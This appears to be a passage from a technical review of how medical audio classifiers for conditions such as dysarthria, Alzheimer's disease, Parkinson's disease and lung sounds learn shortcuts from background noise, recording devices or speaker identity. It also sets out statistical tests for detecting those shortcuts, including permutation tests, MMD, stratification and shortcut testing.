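The most striking evidence from speech research comes from recordings with the speech removed. In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) examined two collections that researchers often use to develop tests for dysarthria. Both were created for speech recognition, where varied recording conditions can make the software more robust. UA-Speech contains 15 people with cerebral palsy and 13 without dysarthria. TORGO is about half that size, and its patients have cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement.

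The patients' recordings were noisier in both collections, with an average speech-to-noise ratio about 11 decibels lower in UA-Speech and 6 decibels lower in TORGO. These are automatic estimates, and impaired speech can distort them. They also varied a lot from one recording to the next.

Schu and colleagues used speech-recognition software to separate the speech from the gaps around it. They then trained seven existing kinds of classifier on the speech alone, the gaps alone, or the whole recordings, always testing on a speaker who was not in the training set. With the gaps from UA-Speech, five of the seven classified more than 95% of speakers correctly, and two of those got every speaker right. These are some of the accuracies for TORGO:

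| Method | Speech | Gaps | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs with a support vector machine | 60.0% | 88.9% | 57.8% |
| Network trained to compress and classify spectrograms | 71.1% | 100.0% | 91.1% |
| Convolutional neural network | 53.3% | 77.8% | 68.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0, further trained on TORGO | 60.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |

(wav2vec 2.0 is a network that other researchers had trained on a large amount of speech. The paper counts 14 speakers in TORGO, but several of its percentages are only possible with 15, the usual number.)

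A silent gap should contain little information about how clearly someone speaks. It may contain a patient's breathing, or scraps of speech that the software failed to recognise, which could happen more often with dysarthria. These are unlikely to explain why classifiers did so much better on the gaps than on the speech. Background noise is a more plausible explanation, and an average difference of 11 decibels should be easy to hear. If the classifiers did rely on the noise, it is another cue that people could hear but did not notice.

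The results show that the gaps contained a usable shortcut, but not that every model trained on whole recordings used it. In TORGO, the support vector machine classified 88.9% of speakers correctly from the gaps but only 57.8% from whole recordings, so it can't have made much use of the noise when speech was present. The spectrogram network probably did use the noise, since adding the gaps to the speech raised its accuracy from 71.1% to 91.1%.

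Jouaiti and Ma also tested TORGO, along with datasets for depression and Parkinson's disease. With one common set of acoustic features, TORGO's silent segments gave an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the full recordings. The score for silence was still 0.92 after all the recordings were adjusted to the same loudness, so loudness alone does not explain it. But they tested on only about a fifth of the speakers, which for TORGO means three people.

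Their evidence for the other conditions is weaker. In recorded interviews with 275 people, 24% of whom had depression, silence alone and full recordings both scored 0.74 with wav2vec 2.0. The equal scores could reflect a shortcut, but the scoring gives more weight to the larger group, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66.

The two Parkinson's datasets gave different results. In the smaller one, with 37 people, models scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on silence and between 0.74 and 0.87 on full recordings, so there is little reason to suspect that they relied on the silence. In the larger one, with 112 people, models using two of the three sets of features scored almost as well on silence as on full recordings. Noise-reduction software then lowered the scores for silence to between 0.48 and 0.62 but hardly affected those for full recordings. The background therefore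 probably contained some information, but models could do about as well without it. Everyone in this dataset was reportedly recorded with the same equipment in the same conditions, which makes the source of that information harder to explain.

### Alzheimer's disease and background noise

The strongest case in speech involves the Pitt corpus, the largest publicly accessible collection for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. Participants describe a drawing of someone stealing cookies in a kitchen. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used recordings from 168 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's and 99 healthy people. They trained wav2vec 2.0 separately on the whole recordings, the participants' speech, and the silences joined together. They then did the same with Mandarin descriptions of the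 same picture, recorded at a Shanghai hospital.

Next, they removed steady background noise from all the recordings, adjusted the volume, and trained the networks again. The accuracies were:

| Recordings | Whole | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, cleaned | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, cleaned | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% |

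The network could identify almost everyone with Alzheimer's from just the silences in the original Pitt recordings. After the recordings were cleaned, it did no better with the silences than a program that always answered "Alzheimer's", which would have been right for about 63% of the people.

Even if people with Alzheimer's pause for longer, that can't easily explain the result, because Liu and colleagues joined the silences together and did not use their individual lengths. The cleaning also didn't seem to destroy useful information about speech, since it made little difference to the Mandarin results. The 15-point fall for whole Pitt recordings is therefore good evidence that the original network's diagnoses depended partly on background noise, which makes this a demonstrated shortcut.

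Liu and colleagues also trained a network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' voices. It classified the participants correctly 83.1% of the time from the interviewers' voices, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. Interviewers may speak differently to someone who is struggling, for example by offering more prompts, and the network might detect that. It might also detect background noise, since the interviewer and participant were in the same room.

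It is less clear whether people could have heard the difference. Liu and colleagues show spectrograms of one silence from each group and find them easy to tell apart, but they did not play the silences to listeners. The noise may have been too faint to hear, or nobody may have been listening for it. It could have affected a lot of research. At the time, Google Scholar listed 543 papers that cited the Pitt corpus, although some researchers had used versions from which competition organisers had already removed the noise. In two of those versions, classifying by silence alone was only 56.7% and 61.3% accurate.

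### Recognising the speaker in Parkinson's studies

A model can also learn to recognise the person speaking, as Frost found with tuberculosis coughs. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) introduces a way to measure how much this inflates a model's score and applies it to mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease recorded their voices on smartphones.

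The method assigns the diagnoses to people at random. Someone with 100 recordings might change from "Parkinson's" to "healthy", in which case all 100 are relabelled. The researchers then split the recordings at random into training and test sets, so nearly everyone appears in both. Because the new labels are unrelated to the disease, a model can score well only by identifying each speaker and applying the label that person had in training.

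Chaibub Neto and colleagues tested a model with fake diagnoses 1,000 times, using at least 100 recordings from each of 22 men, 11 of whom had Parkinson's. The ROC-AUCs with the fake diagnoses centred on 0.95. The score with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of the same range, so the model had learned to recognise the speakers and little or nothing about Parkinson's.

The effect shrank with 42 and then 240 people, presumably because more people are harder to tell apart. It was also smaller in a test that measured how participants tapped on the screen. In that test, the model's score with real diagnoses was higher than nearly all of its scores with fake ones, so it must have learned something about the disease as well.

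This mistake was common at the time. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review of 62 papers that used repeated measurements for diagnosis, 28 of which put the same people in both the training and test sets. Some researchers defended the practice, arguing that people differ so much that a model needs examples from everyone, and that keeping each person's recordings in one set makes a good model look bad. Chaibub Neto and colleagues agree that their models learned too little about Parkinson's when they separated people this way, but they recommend recruiting more participants instead of putting the same people in both sets. An earlier version of their work, *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), reports that the voice model could not detect the disease at all when they kept people separate.

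The test therefore demonstrates a shortcut, but researchers can remove it by dividing the data properly. The shortcut doesn't depend on sounds that people can't hear. People recognise each other by voice, and a clinician who heard the same 22 men a hundred times each would probably learn to recognise them too.

Testing a classifier on new people does not help if the people with and without the disease come from different places. *Causal bootstrapping* (2019) describes an attempt to combine Parkinson's recordings from three laboratories in different countries. The participants spoke different languages, and the mix of ages and sexes varied slightly. A classifier trained on the combined data did well on new data in which these differences were still linked to the diagnosis. It did much worse when the researchers removed the link, which they took as strong evidence that it relied on the differences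 between the experiments. Any listener would notice some of these differences, such as the language, but others could include equipment, so the result shows that the classifier used a shortcut without identifying which sound it used.

### Stethoscopes, phones and the sounds of the chest

Doctors have to learn how heart and lung sounds come through a particular stethoscope, and algorithms face a similar problem with electronic stethoscopes and phones. Sandle (2026) reports in *Could a smartphone listen for childhood lung problems* that researchers in South Korea have developed a system to address this problem on phones, where the same lung sound can give an algorithm very different input depending on the device. The difficulty here is unfamiliar equipment, so this isn't an example of a shortcut.

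In two public datasets of chest sounds, the recording equipment may also help predict the label. One dataset combines heart recordings from several studies that used different stethoscopes. In *Towards Domain Invariant Heart Sound Abnormality Detection using Learnable Filterbanks* (2019), researchers calculated 6,373 acoustic features for each recording and plotted them so that similar recordings were close together. The recordings formed a separate group for each type of stethoscope, and none of the groups corresponded clearly to normal or abnormal hearts.

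In one part of the dataset, which used a single type of stethoscope, 292 of the 409 recordings were abnormal. If that proportion differs in other parts, a model could use the type of stethoscope to help predict the label. This shortcut is plausible, but these figures don't show that any classifier used it.

The ICBHI 2017 lung-sound dataset, the main benchmark for software that detects crackles and wheezes, contains 6,898 breathing cycles from 126 patients. *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification* (Kontogiannis, Tzamalis and Nikoletseas, 2026) found that one of the dataset's four recording devices, the AKGC417L microphone, provided 63% of the cycles and more than 80% of the cycles labelled as having only crackles. These figures imply that at least 34% of that microphone's cycles had this label, compared with at most 15% for the other three devices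 combined.

Knowing the device therefore helps to predict the label, but only modestly. If the microphone provided exactly 80% of the crackle cycles, a model that recognised only the microphone would have an ROC-AUC of about 0.62 for detecting them. The researchers recorded 122 of the 126 patients on only one device, so it is difficult to tell whether the difference came from the microphone or the patients. Staff may have used the microphone for people with more severe lung disease.

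The odds of crackles also varied with recording position, and were two to four times as high at the back of the chest as over the windpipe. A model might therefore use the sound of the windpipe as a cue that a breathing cycle is normal, although this link may partly reflect real differences in how diseases affect each part of the airways.

Ordinary networks seem to represent the recording device. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Stethoscope-guided Supervised Contrastive Learning for Cross-domain Adaptation on Respiratory Sound Classification*, plotted a standard network's embeddings of the official test recordings and found that they grouped by device. After they trained the network in a way that discouraged this grouping, the groups mixed together and the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 59.6% to 61.7%.

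If the network had been getting many answers right by recognising the device, discouraging this should have lowered its score, because the same microphone also recorded most of the crackles in the test set. The score instead rose slightly, which suggests that differences between devices had hurt the network's performance more than they had helped it. But the scores varied between training runs by almost as much as they improved, and the new training method may have helped for other reasons.

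Kontogiannis and colleagues did nearly the opposite. They gave their network the recording device as an input, along with the position on the chest, the patient's age and body mass index, and the length of the breath. The score rose from 60.2% to 64.1%. They think this helped the network adjust for the effects of the equipment. It might also have made the shortcut easier to use, because the network no longer had to identify the device from the sound. Results on the official test set can't distinguish between these explanations, because the AKGC417L also provided more than 80% of the crackle labels there.

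Any device shortcut in this dataset would probably involve audible frequencies, because the researchers converted the recordings to 16 kHz, which removed everything above 8,000 Hz. A doctor might well notice that one device sounded duller or noisier than another without connecting the difference to the diagnosis. Doctors already listen for the crackles and wheezes themselves.

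## How can a shortcut that nobody can hear be detected?

Listening to the recordings is a sensible first step, and it might have exposed the missing frequencies in the 2021 COVID-19 competition. But the much larger differences between people's coughs can hide a small difference between phones, so no single recording sounds odd. Listeners who know the diagnoses may also hear differences that aren't there. And even if patients' recordings do sound different, this doesn't show that a model uses the difference.

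The trace a phone leaves in a recording can act as a shortcut only if it is linked to the diagnosis and the model's output depends on it. Most tests check just one thing, either that the trace is present, that it is linked to the diagnosis, or that the output depends on it, so researchers usually need several tests.

They also need to know where clinics will use the model. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confounder as a variable that affects the data and whose link to the target differs between the sample and the population of interest. By this definition, age isn't a confounder if its link to tuberculosis is the same in the training data as at the clinics that will use the model. A link between tuberculosis and a brand of phone is much less likely to be the same in both.

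### Predicting the diagnosis without the sound

The easiest test uses no sound. Researchers train a simple model to predict the diagnosis from details of each recording, such as the phone, clinic, date, staff member, file format and sampling rate, and test it on held-out people. A high ROC-AUC means that a shortcut is available, and it shows roughly how well a sound model could do without detecting any disease. In the earlier example, site A had 80 patients and 20 non-patients, site B had the reverse, and each site had its own phone, so the ROC-AUC would be 0.80.

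Raw counts can also help reveal a shortcut. Only 30 cough recordings in the COVID-19 competition had low sampling rates, so adding the sampling rate to the list might hardly have changed the ROC-AUC. But a simple table would have shown that all 30 came from infected people.

This test misses anything that nobody wrote down, such as a new microphone cover. Researchers can recover some missing details from the audio files, including the highest frequency present, the noise level and the length of the silence before the first cough. A high score also doesn't show that a model used the shortcut, only that it could have.

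*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* trained a classifier to recognise people from their brain-wave recordings, without telling it who had depression, and then looked up the diagnosis of whoever it recognised. This gave a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.000 when each person's recordings were in both the training and test sets. An ordinary depression classifier still scored 0.959 when it was tested on people who were not in its training set. Recognising people was therefore a shortcut that could explain a perfect score, but the recordings also seem to have contained information about depression.

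### Looking for the phone in the embedding

To test whether a network encodes which phone made a recording, researchers can freeze the network, compute its embedding of each recording, and train a simple classifier to predict the phone from the embedding. They should do this separately for people with and without the disease. Otherwise, in the two-site example, the classifier could identify the phone correctly 80% of the time even if the network detected only tuberculosis, because 80% of the patients came from one site.

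If the phone can be predicted from the network's embedding, the embedding contains information about the phone, but the network may not use it for the diagnosis. Phones are so easy to recognise that the embedding is likely to contain some trace of them anyway. Checking whether that trace gets stronger when the training data link the phone to the disease is more informative.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) observed this with age in chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs). A simple model could predict a person's age from these networks' embeddings with an average error of 11.8 years. When Brown and colleagues selected the training images so that people with effusion were 11.2 years older on average than those without it, the error fell to 9.18 years. The networks had learned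 more information about age because age had become more useful for detecting effusion.

Even if the simple classifier can't predict the phone, the trace may still be there in a form too complicated for that classifier to find.

### Measuring the distance between groups of recordings

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two groups of recordings are. It starts with a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two recordings. A common choice is

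k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where x and y are the two embeddings and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as they get further apart. The number σ sets how quickly it falls.

*A Kernel Approach to Multivariate Generalized Gammas Convolutions* (2026) gives the squared MMD in a form that is easy to calculate:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

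X and X′ are two recordings drawn at random from one group, Y and Y′ are two from the other, and E means the average. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups.

As an invented example, suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between coughs recorded on phone A, 0.50 between coughs recorded on phone B, and 0.40 between a cough from each. The squared MMD between the phones is then 0.60 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.30. If the average similarity is 0.48 among patients, 0.46 among non-patients, and 0.465 between the two groups, the squared MMD between the groups is 0.48 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.465 = 0.01. The recordings would then differ much more by phone than by disease, as Zhang and colleagues found with real coughs.

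The name maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) reflects an equivalent definition, given in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), which credits Gretton and colleagues with introducing the measure in 2012. MMD is the largest difference in average value between the two groups for any function in a large family of functions of limited size. When researchers estimate MMD from a sample, they leave out comparisons of a recording with itself, which would always give a similarity of 1.

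Two samples from the same source should have a small MMD, but it usually won't be exactly zero because of chance. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) describes tests that set a threshold to allow for this. One way to set the threshold is to shuffle the group labels many times and see how large the MMD gets by chance. With coughs, researchers should keep each person's coughs under one label when shuffling, because coughs from the same person resemble each other.

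A large MMD between phones may come from differences between the people recorded, unless the same people coughed into both phones. It also doesn't show that a classifier uses the difference. The result depends on σ, since a very large σ makes all recordings look alike. MMD is a single number, so it doesn't show which properties of the sound differ. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate this in depth, partly because phone makers don't document how their microphones and software process sound.

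### Scoring the silence

Tests on the input alter the recording and measure how the score changes. One of the simplest removes the coughs or speech and trains a new model on what remains. If the new model predicts the diagnosis, the background contains information about it.

Jouaiti and Ma removed speech using software that estimates how likely each moment is to contain it. They initially counted a moment as speech only if the estimate was at least 0.8, and they added a 30-millisecond margin around it. If the software found no speech in a recording, they lowered the threshold until it did. A threshold as high as 0.8 could leave quiet or slurred speech in the "silence", and such speech may be more common in patients with a speech disorder. Jouaiti and Ma also scored the first second of each recording separately and counted how often it contained no speech.

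Silence can also contain real signs of disease. In *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025), adding the silences to the speech raised the ROC-AUC by 10% to 15% when separating two groups. The researchers think this is because people with dementia hesitate and struggle to find words. Using the same total length of silence from everyone would remove some of this effect. For coughs, a few seconds recorded in the empty room before the patient enters would be better still, because they can't contain the patient's breathing.

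The same dementia research also tested interviewers' voices. One network had an ROC-AUC of 0.81 when given both the participant's and the interviewer's voices, about 4% higher than with the participant's alone and 5% higher than with the interviewer's alone. As with the interviewers' voices in the Pitt recordings, this doesn't prove that the network was detecting the room.

If a model can't predict the diagnosis from silence, it may still be using the microphone's effect on the cough itself.

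### Adding or removing a suspected sound

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the background sound. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tried this with everyday sounds. They trained one classifier on bird recordings that all contained wind and another on bird recordings without it. They did the same for four other pairs of sounds, such as cars with male speech. They tested each classifier on clips with and without the extra sound.

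The classifier trained with wind scored 0.889 on bird clips with wind and 0.713 on clips without it, where the score is the average of sensitivity and specificity for the target sound. Four of the five classifiers trained with an extra sound did significantly worse without it. The fifth, a dog classifier trained with ticking clocks, did about equally well without them.

The bird clips with and without wind were different clips, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of the extra sound, although Bolaños and colleagues say it does. Even the classifier trained without wind scored higher on the windy clips (0.845) than on the others (0.762). So up to about half of the 0.176 drop may have occurred because the birds in the windy clips were easier to recognise.

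Researchers could test whether a cough classifier relies on background sound by placing a patient's cough over the background from a non-patient's recording, and vice versa. If the predicted risk changes with the background, the model relies on it. The editing itself could leave traces that affect the model, so researchers should also swap backgrounds between people with the same diagnosis for comparison.

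### Filtering and re-encoding

Researchers can filter a band of frequencies out of every recording. If they test the existing model on the filtered recordings, its score may fall because it was not trained on recordings like them. Training a new model on the filtered recordings avoids this problem and shows how well the remaining frequencies predict the diagnosis. Even then, a lower score shows that the removed band was useful, but not whether the useful part came from the lungs or the phone.

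To test whether a model relies on differences in file format, researchers can convert every recording to the same sampling rate and format, then train the model again. If the score falls, those differences may have helped the original model, although the conversion may also have removed signs of disease.

Converting files can leave traces. To hide differences in the highest frequency each file contains, researchers would have to cut every file off at the lowest of those limits. Compressing every file in the same way may not hide that some had already been compressed.

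A more informative test is to take high-quality recordings and save each one in every format. The cough is then the same in each version, so any change in the model's score comes from the format. If recordings consistently score higher in the format that was more common among patients in the training data, the model has probably learned to associate that format with the disease.

### Recording the same cough on several devices

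The same approach works for phones. Researchers place several phones in front of a person, record one cough on all of them, and compare the scores. Because the cough is the same, any difference comes from the phones or their positions. Swapping the phones' positions for some people would separate these two effects.

If an unfamiliar phone makes the model's scores less accurate but not generally higher or lower, the model is sensitive to equipment but hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut. A shortcut is much more likely if both patients and non-patients score higher on the phone that recorded more patients in training.

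A paired test covers only the phones researchers include. It also can't detect a shortcut based on something all the phones pick up, such as room noise. Where new recordings aren't possible, researchers can use simulated phones like those Ewert and colleagues used, but these omit software such as gain control and noise suppression.

### Comparing scores within and between sites

Tests on a model's output require only its scores and some facts about each person. One such test is stratifying, which means calculating the ROC-AUC separately at each site, where everyone is recorded on the same phone. If the model does well overall but not within sites, it has probably been telling sites apart rather than patients.

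Matching means selecting patients and non-patients who are alike in some way, such as site or age. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, warns that researchers may lose most of their participants if the groups are very unbalanced. Matching would leave the two-site study with 20 patients and 20 non-patients at each site, or 80 of its 200 people. Neither method helps with confounders that nobody measured.

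*Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) proposes two checks that don't require discarding anyone. The first is whether the model's score is related to the confounder among people with the same diagnosis. The second is whether the score is related to the diagnosis among people with the same value of the confounder. For example, if the score varies with the phone among people with the same diagnosis, but is unrelated to the diagnosis among people recorded on the same phone, the model has learned only about the phone.

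They applied these checks to age in mPower, the smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. Matching people by age worked as intended, but when the team instead subtracted the estimated effect of age from each measurement, the classifier still learned about age. Weighting some people more than others seemed to work when the team looked for straight-line relationships, but a test for other kinds suggested that some of the link with age remained. So researchers who say they have adjusted for the phone or site should also check that the adjustment worked.

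With data from several sites, researchers can also check whether predicted risk rises with the local disease rate, as Zhang and colleagues did for countries. If a model recognised only the site and gave everyone there the local disease rate, predicted risk plotted against that rate would have a slope of 1, both among people with the disease and among those without it. The slope in each group would be 0 if the model responded only to the disease.

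The slope of 1.20 among people without tuberculosis came from a network trained on equal numbers of coughs with and without the disease, which changes the predicted risks. With this training, a model that recognised only the country would have a slope of about 1.1, based on the tuberculosis rates of the three countries in the paper's other CODA models. The slope of 1.20 is therefore close to what a model that could not detect tuberculosis would produce, although the network may also have detected some disease.

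Lung damage from past infections could also make the slope steep among people without the disease. Among patients, the slope could be steep if illness is more severe where the disease is common.

### Shuffling the diagnoses

Restricted permutation tests whether a model has learned anything beyond the site. Researchers shuffle the diagnoses among people at the same site, so site A still has 80 "patients" and site B still has 20, but the labels no longer match who is ill. They train and test the model on the shuffled labels, and repeat this many times. If the score with the real labels is higher than nearly all the scores with shuffled ones, the model has learned more than the link between site and diagnosis.

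Chaibub Neto showed this with simulated data. When the confounder and the disease both strongly affected the measurements, the ROC-AUC was about 0.98 with the real labels and close to 0.9 with shuffled labels. When only the confounder affected the measurements, the ROC-AUC with the real labels was about 0.75, and 59% of the shuffles gave a value at least as high. When the confounder was unrelated to the diagnosis, the ROC-AUCs with shuffled labels centred on 0.5.

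It is tempting to treat the average shuffled score as the site's contribution, and Chaibub Neto originally did. The 2019 paper by Chaibub Neto and colleagues shows that this is wrong if the disease also affects the sound. Let c be the correlation between site and diagnosis, s the effect of the site on some feature of the sound, and d the effect of the disease on it. If all the variables have the same spread, the average covariance between the feature and the shuffled diagnosis is

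sc + dc²

Only the term sc is due to the site's effect on the sound. In the two-site example, c is 0.6. If the phones and rooms were identical, s would be 0, but the average covariance would still be 0.36d.

A shuffled score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the recordings contain a trace of the phone. A cough that sounds like tuberculosis probably came from site A, where most of the shuffled labels are positive. A network that detected tuberculosis perfectly but couldn't recognise the phones at all would therefore have an ROC-AUC of about 0.68 with the shuffled labels. Comparing the real score with the shuffled ones is still a valid way to test whether the model has learned something beyond the site, but it may have learned another confounder that nobody recorded.

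To test whether a model recognises individuals, researchers shuffle the diagnoses between people, as in the mPower voice study. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* explains that the model's scores on the shuffled data should centre on 0.5 if each person is in only the training set or only the test set. The method is therefore a useful check for leakage. If researchers believe they have separated people properly but the scores average 0.6, some recordings may be filed under the wrong person. However, shuffling diagnoses across sites breaks the link between site and diagnosis, so this test can't reveal a shortcut based on the site.

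It also assumes that each person has a single diagnosis. If the same people make recordings when they are ill and when they are well, researchers could shuffle the labels within each person instead. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest this but leave it for future work.

### Testing on another site or study

In a leave-one-site-out test, researchers train a model on all sites except one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat this for each site. If everyone at the remaining site used the same phone, the model can't raise its ROC-AUC there by recognising phones.

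A low score at a site the model wasn't trained on has several possible causes, and comparing it with two other scores helps narrow them down. If a model trained on all sites has a much higher ROC-AUC overall than within each site, it probably benefits from telling sites apart, although the gap could also arise because some sites have sicker patients. If its ROC-AUC within a site is much higher than that of a model trained without data from that site, unfamiliar equipment or patients are probably part of the problem.

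A good score on a site left out of training doesn't rule out a shortcut that all the sites share. If every clinic recorded patients in a tuberculosis ward and non-patients in a waiting room, the model could use the difference between the rooms at every clinic, including the one left out.

External validation is a stronger test because a different team usually chose the equipment and procedures. Researchers should keep the threshold from the original study, since the ROC-AUC can miss a serious failure. If everyone in the new study uses a phone that raises all the scores by the same amount, the order of the scores doesn't change, so neither does the ROC-AUC, but many more healthy people will score above the threshold. External validation can also show that a model fails without showing why, as in the Lima results.

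### Making a network more or less aware of the confounder

Most of these tests show whether information about a confounder is present or whether scores vary with it. Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing method checks whether a network's errors depend on how much information about the confounder the network contains.

Brown and colleagues gave a chest X-ray network two outputs, one for effusion and one for the person's age. Training normally adjusts a network to improve all its outputs. They varied the strength of the adjustments for age, and in some networks reversed them so that training removed information about age. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, 125 in total.

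For each network, they measured how well a simple model could predict age from the embedding. The average error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for a model that predicted the average age for everyone. They also measured how much the network's sensitivity and false-alarm rate changed with age. If networks that contain more information about age also have error rates that vary more with age, this is evidence of a shortcut.

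The correlation between the age-prediction error and the unevenness was −0.22 for the original data. It is negative because a smaller error means more information about age. When Brown and colleagues strengthened the link between age and effusion in the training data, the correlation was −0.67. When they removed the link, it was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. The method therefore responded as it should to changes in the strength of the shortcut.

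They also compared networks whose embeddings predicted age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on the balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the biased data. This is strong evidence that the presence of a confounder in an embedding is a poor indicator of whether the network relies on it.

Brown and colleagues' conclusion about a skin-disease network is less convincing. People with acne in the training data were 18.6 years younger on average than people with other conditions, and the network was worse at detecting acne in older patients. The correlation of −0.18 was not significant (p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But this correlation is only slightly weaker than the −0.22 they took as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays. The p-values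 also depend on the number of networks trained, so training more could have made the acne result significant.

They acknowledge that the test doesn't measure the size of a shortcut's effect. The test also needs a recorded confounder, enough people in each group, and networks that differ widely in how much information they contain about the confounder. For coughs, researchers could use the recording phone as the confounder instead of age and compare false-alarm rates between phones. Age can affect the risk of disease, so a network may have a good reason to use it, but the choice of phone doesn't cause tuberculosis.

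More recent software combines many tests. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tried 12 detection methods on artificial embeddings, some of which contained a shortcut. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none, and four never reported one. Requiring at least seven methods to report a shortcut eliminated the false alarms. Three of those seven reports were automatic, so at least four of the five remaining methods had to report a shortcut too.

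Of the ten methods left after excluding the three unreliable ones, between two and five detected the patient's sex in real chest X-rays. Cajas and colleagues define a shortcut as information about an attribute that remains in the embedding after they account for the diagnosis. Brown and colleagues show that a network can contain such information without relying on it, so these detections do not prove that the network uses the patient's sex.

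### What if removing everything above 8 kHz lowers the score?

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the two-site study produces a network with an ROC-AUC of 0.85 on held-out people. The researchers remove everything above 8 kHz from every recording, retrain the network, and get 0.70.

Tuberculosis may change the part of a cough above 8 kHz, in which case the filter removed a real sign of disease. Alternatively, site A's phone may record that band more faintly than site B's. Most patients came from site A, so the network could have learned to associate a faint band with tuberculosis. The filter would then have removed a trace of the phone, and 0.70 would be a better estimate of how well the network detects disease.

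To find out, the researchers calculate the ROC-AUC within each site, where everyone used the same phone. They also return to both sites and record new people on both phones at once. If only one of the explanations is true, they should get these results:

| Measurement | Lost disease signal | Lost device trace |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC within each site, all frequencies | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| ROC-AUC within each site, below 8 kHz | 0.70 | 0.70 |
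| ROC-AUC on each phone for the same coughs, all frequencies | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| ROC-AUC on each phone for the same coughs, below 8 kHz | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Difference between the phones' scores for the same cough, all frequencies | Little or none | About 1.8 standard deviations |
| The same difference, below 8 kHz | Little or none | Little or none |

The difference of 1.8 standard deviations is the amount that the network would have to add to everyone's score at site A to raise an ROC-AUC of 0.70 within each site to 0.85 overall. (This assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group.)

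The ROC-AUC on each phone is a better guide to a lost device trace than a difference between the phones' scores, because it compares only people recorded on that phone. The same cough could get different scores on the two phones even if the band above 8 kHz contains a real sign of disease. If tuberculosis weakens the sound in that band, a phone that also weakens it will make everyone seem more likely to have tuberculosis.

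Real results would probably be mixed. If the ROC-AUC within sites fell from 0.78 to 0.70, the band probably contained both a sign of disease and a trace of the phone. But such a fall would be hard to establish at a site with 80 patients and 20 non-patients, where an ROC-AUC of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.82. Comparing the same people's scores with and without the filter would estimate the fall more precisely.

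A shortcut within a site could also look like a lost disease signal. Suppose staff recorded most patients on days when a machine in the next room gave off a faint hiss above 8 kHz. Both phones would pick up the hiss, and removing it would lower the ROC-AUC within the site and on each phone. The researchers could check for this by scoring the silent parts of each site's recordings, with and without the band above 8 kHz.

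### Choosing which tests to run

This table lists the tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The order would change for a team that already had paired recordings or data from an independent study.

| Test | What it requires | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the diagnosis from acquisition factors | Records of how staff made the recordings | A shortcut is available | Whether the model uses it |
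| Stratify or match, or compare risk with site prevalence | Existing scores | Scores depend on the site as well as the diagnosis | Whether the patients or the equipment differ |
| Measure MMD or predict the phone from the embedding | Existing embeddings | Recordings or embeddings differ by phone | Whether the diagnosis depends on the difference |
| Score the silence | One or more new models | The background predicts the diagnosis | Whether the original model uses it, and whether it contains symptoms |
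| Filter or re-encode every file | One or more new models | A band or format affects performance | Whether the loss is disease signal or device trace |
| Leave out a whole site | A new model for each site | How well the model works at an unfamiliar site | Why it fails, and shortcuts shared by all sites |
| Shuffle diagnoses within sites | Often hundreds of new models | The model has learned something beyond the site | Whether that is disease or another confounder |
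| Shortcut testing | About 100 new networks | Errors depend on information about a known confounder | The size of the effect, and unknown confounders |
| Record the same cough on several devices | New recordings | The device itself changes the score | Effects of the room, staff and patients |
| External validation | An independent study | Whether the model works there | Why it fails, and any shortcut the studies share |

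## Can an explanation show a clinician what the model used?

Most tests for shortcuts need many recordings and measure a model's overall behaviour. A health worker with one patient might want to know what in that patient's cough raised the estimated risk. Attribution methods are meant to show this by giving each part of the recording a number for how much it raised or lowered that estimate.

### Deleting part of the sound

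The simplest approach is to delete part of a recording and see how the score changes. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, cut each recording into segments of 100 milliseconds and made about 3,000 altered copies. In each copy they replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the segments with silence or random noise. They ran the classifier on every copy and converted its probability P into log-odds:

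log(P / (1 − P))

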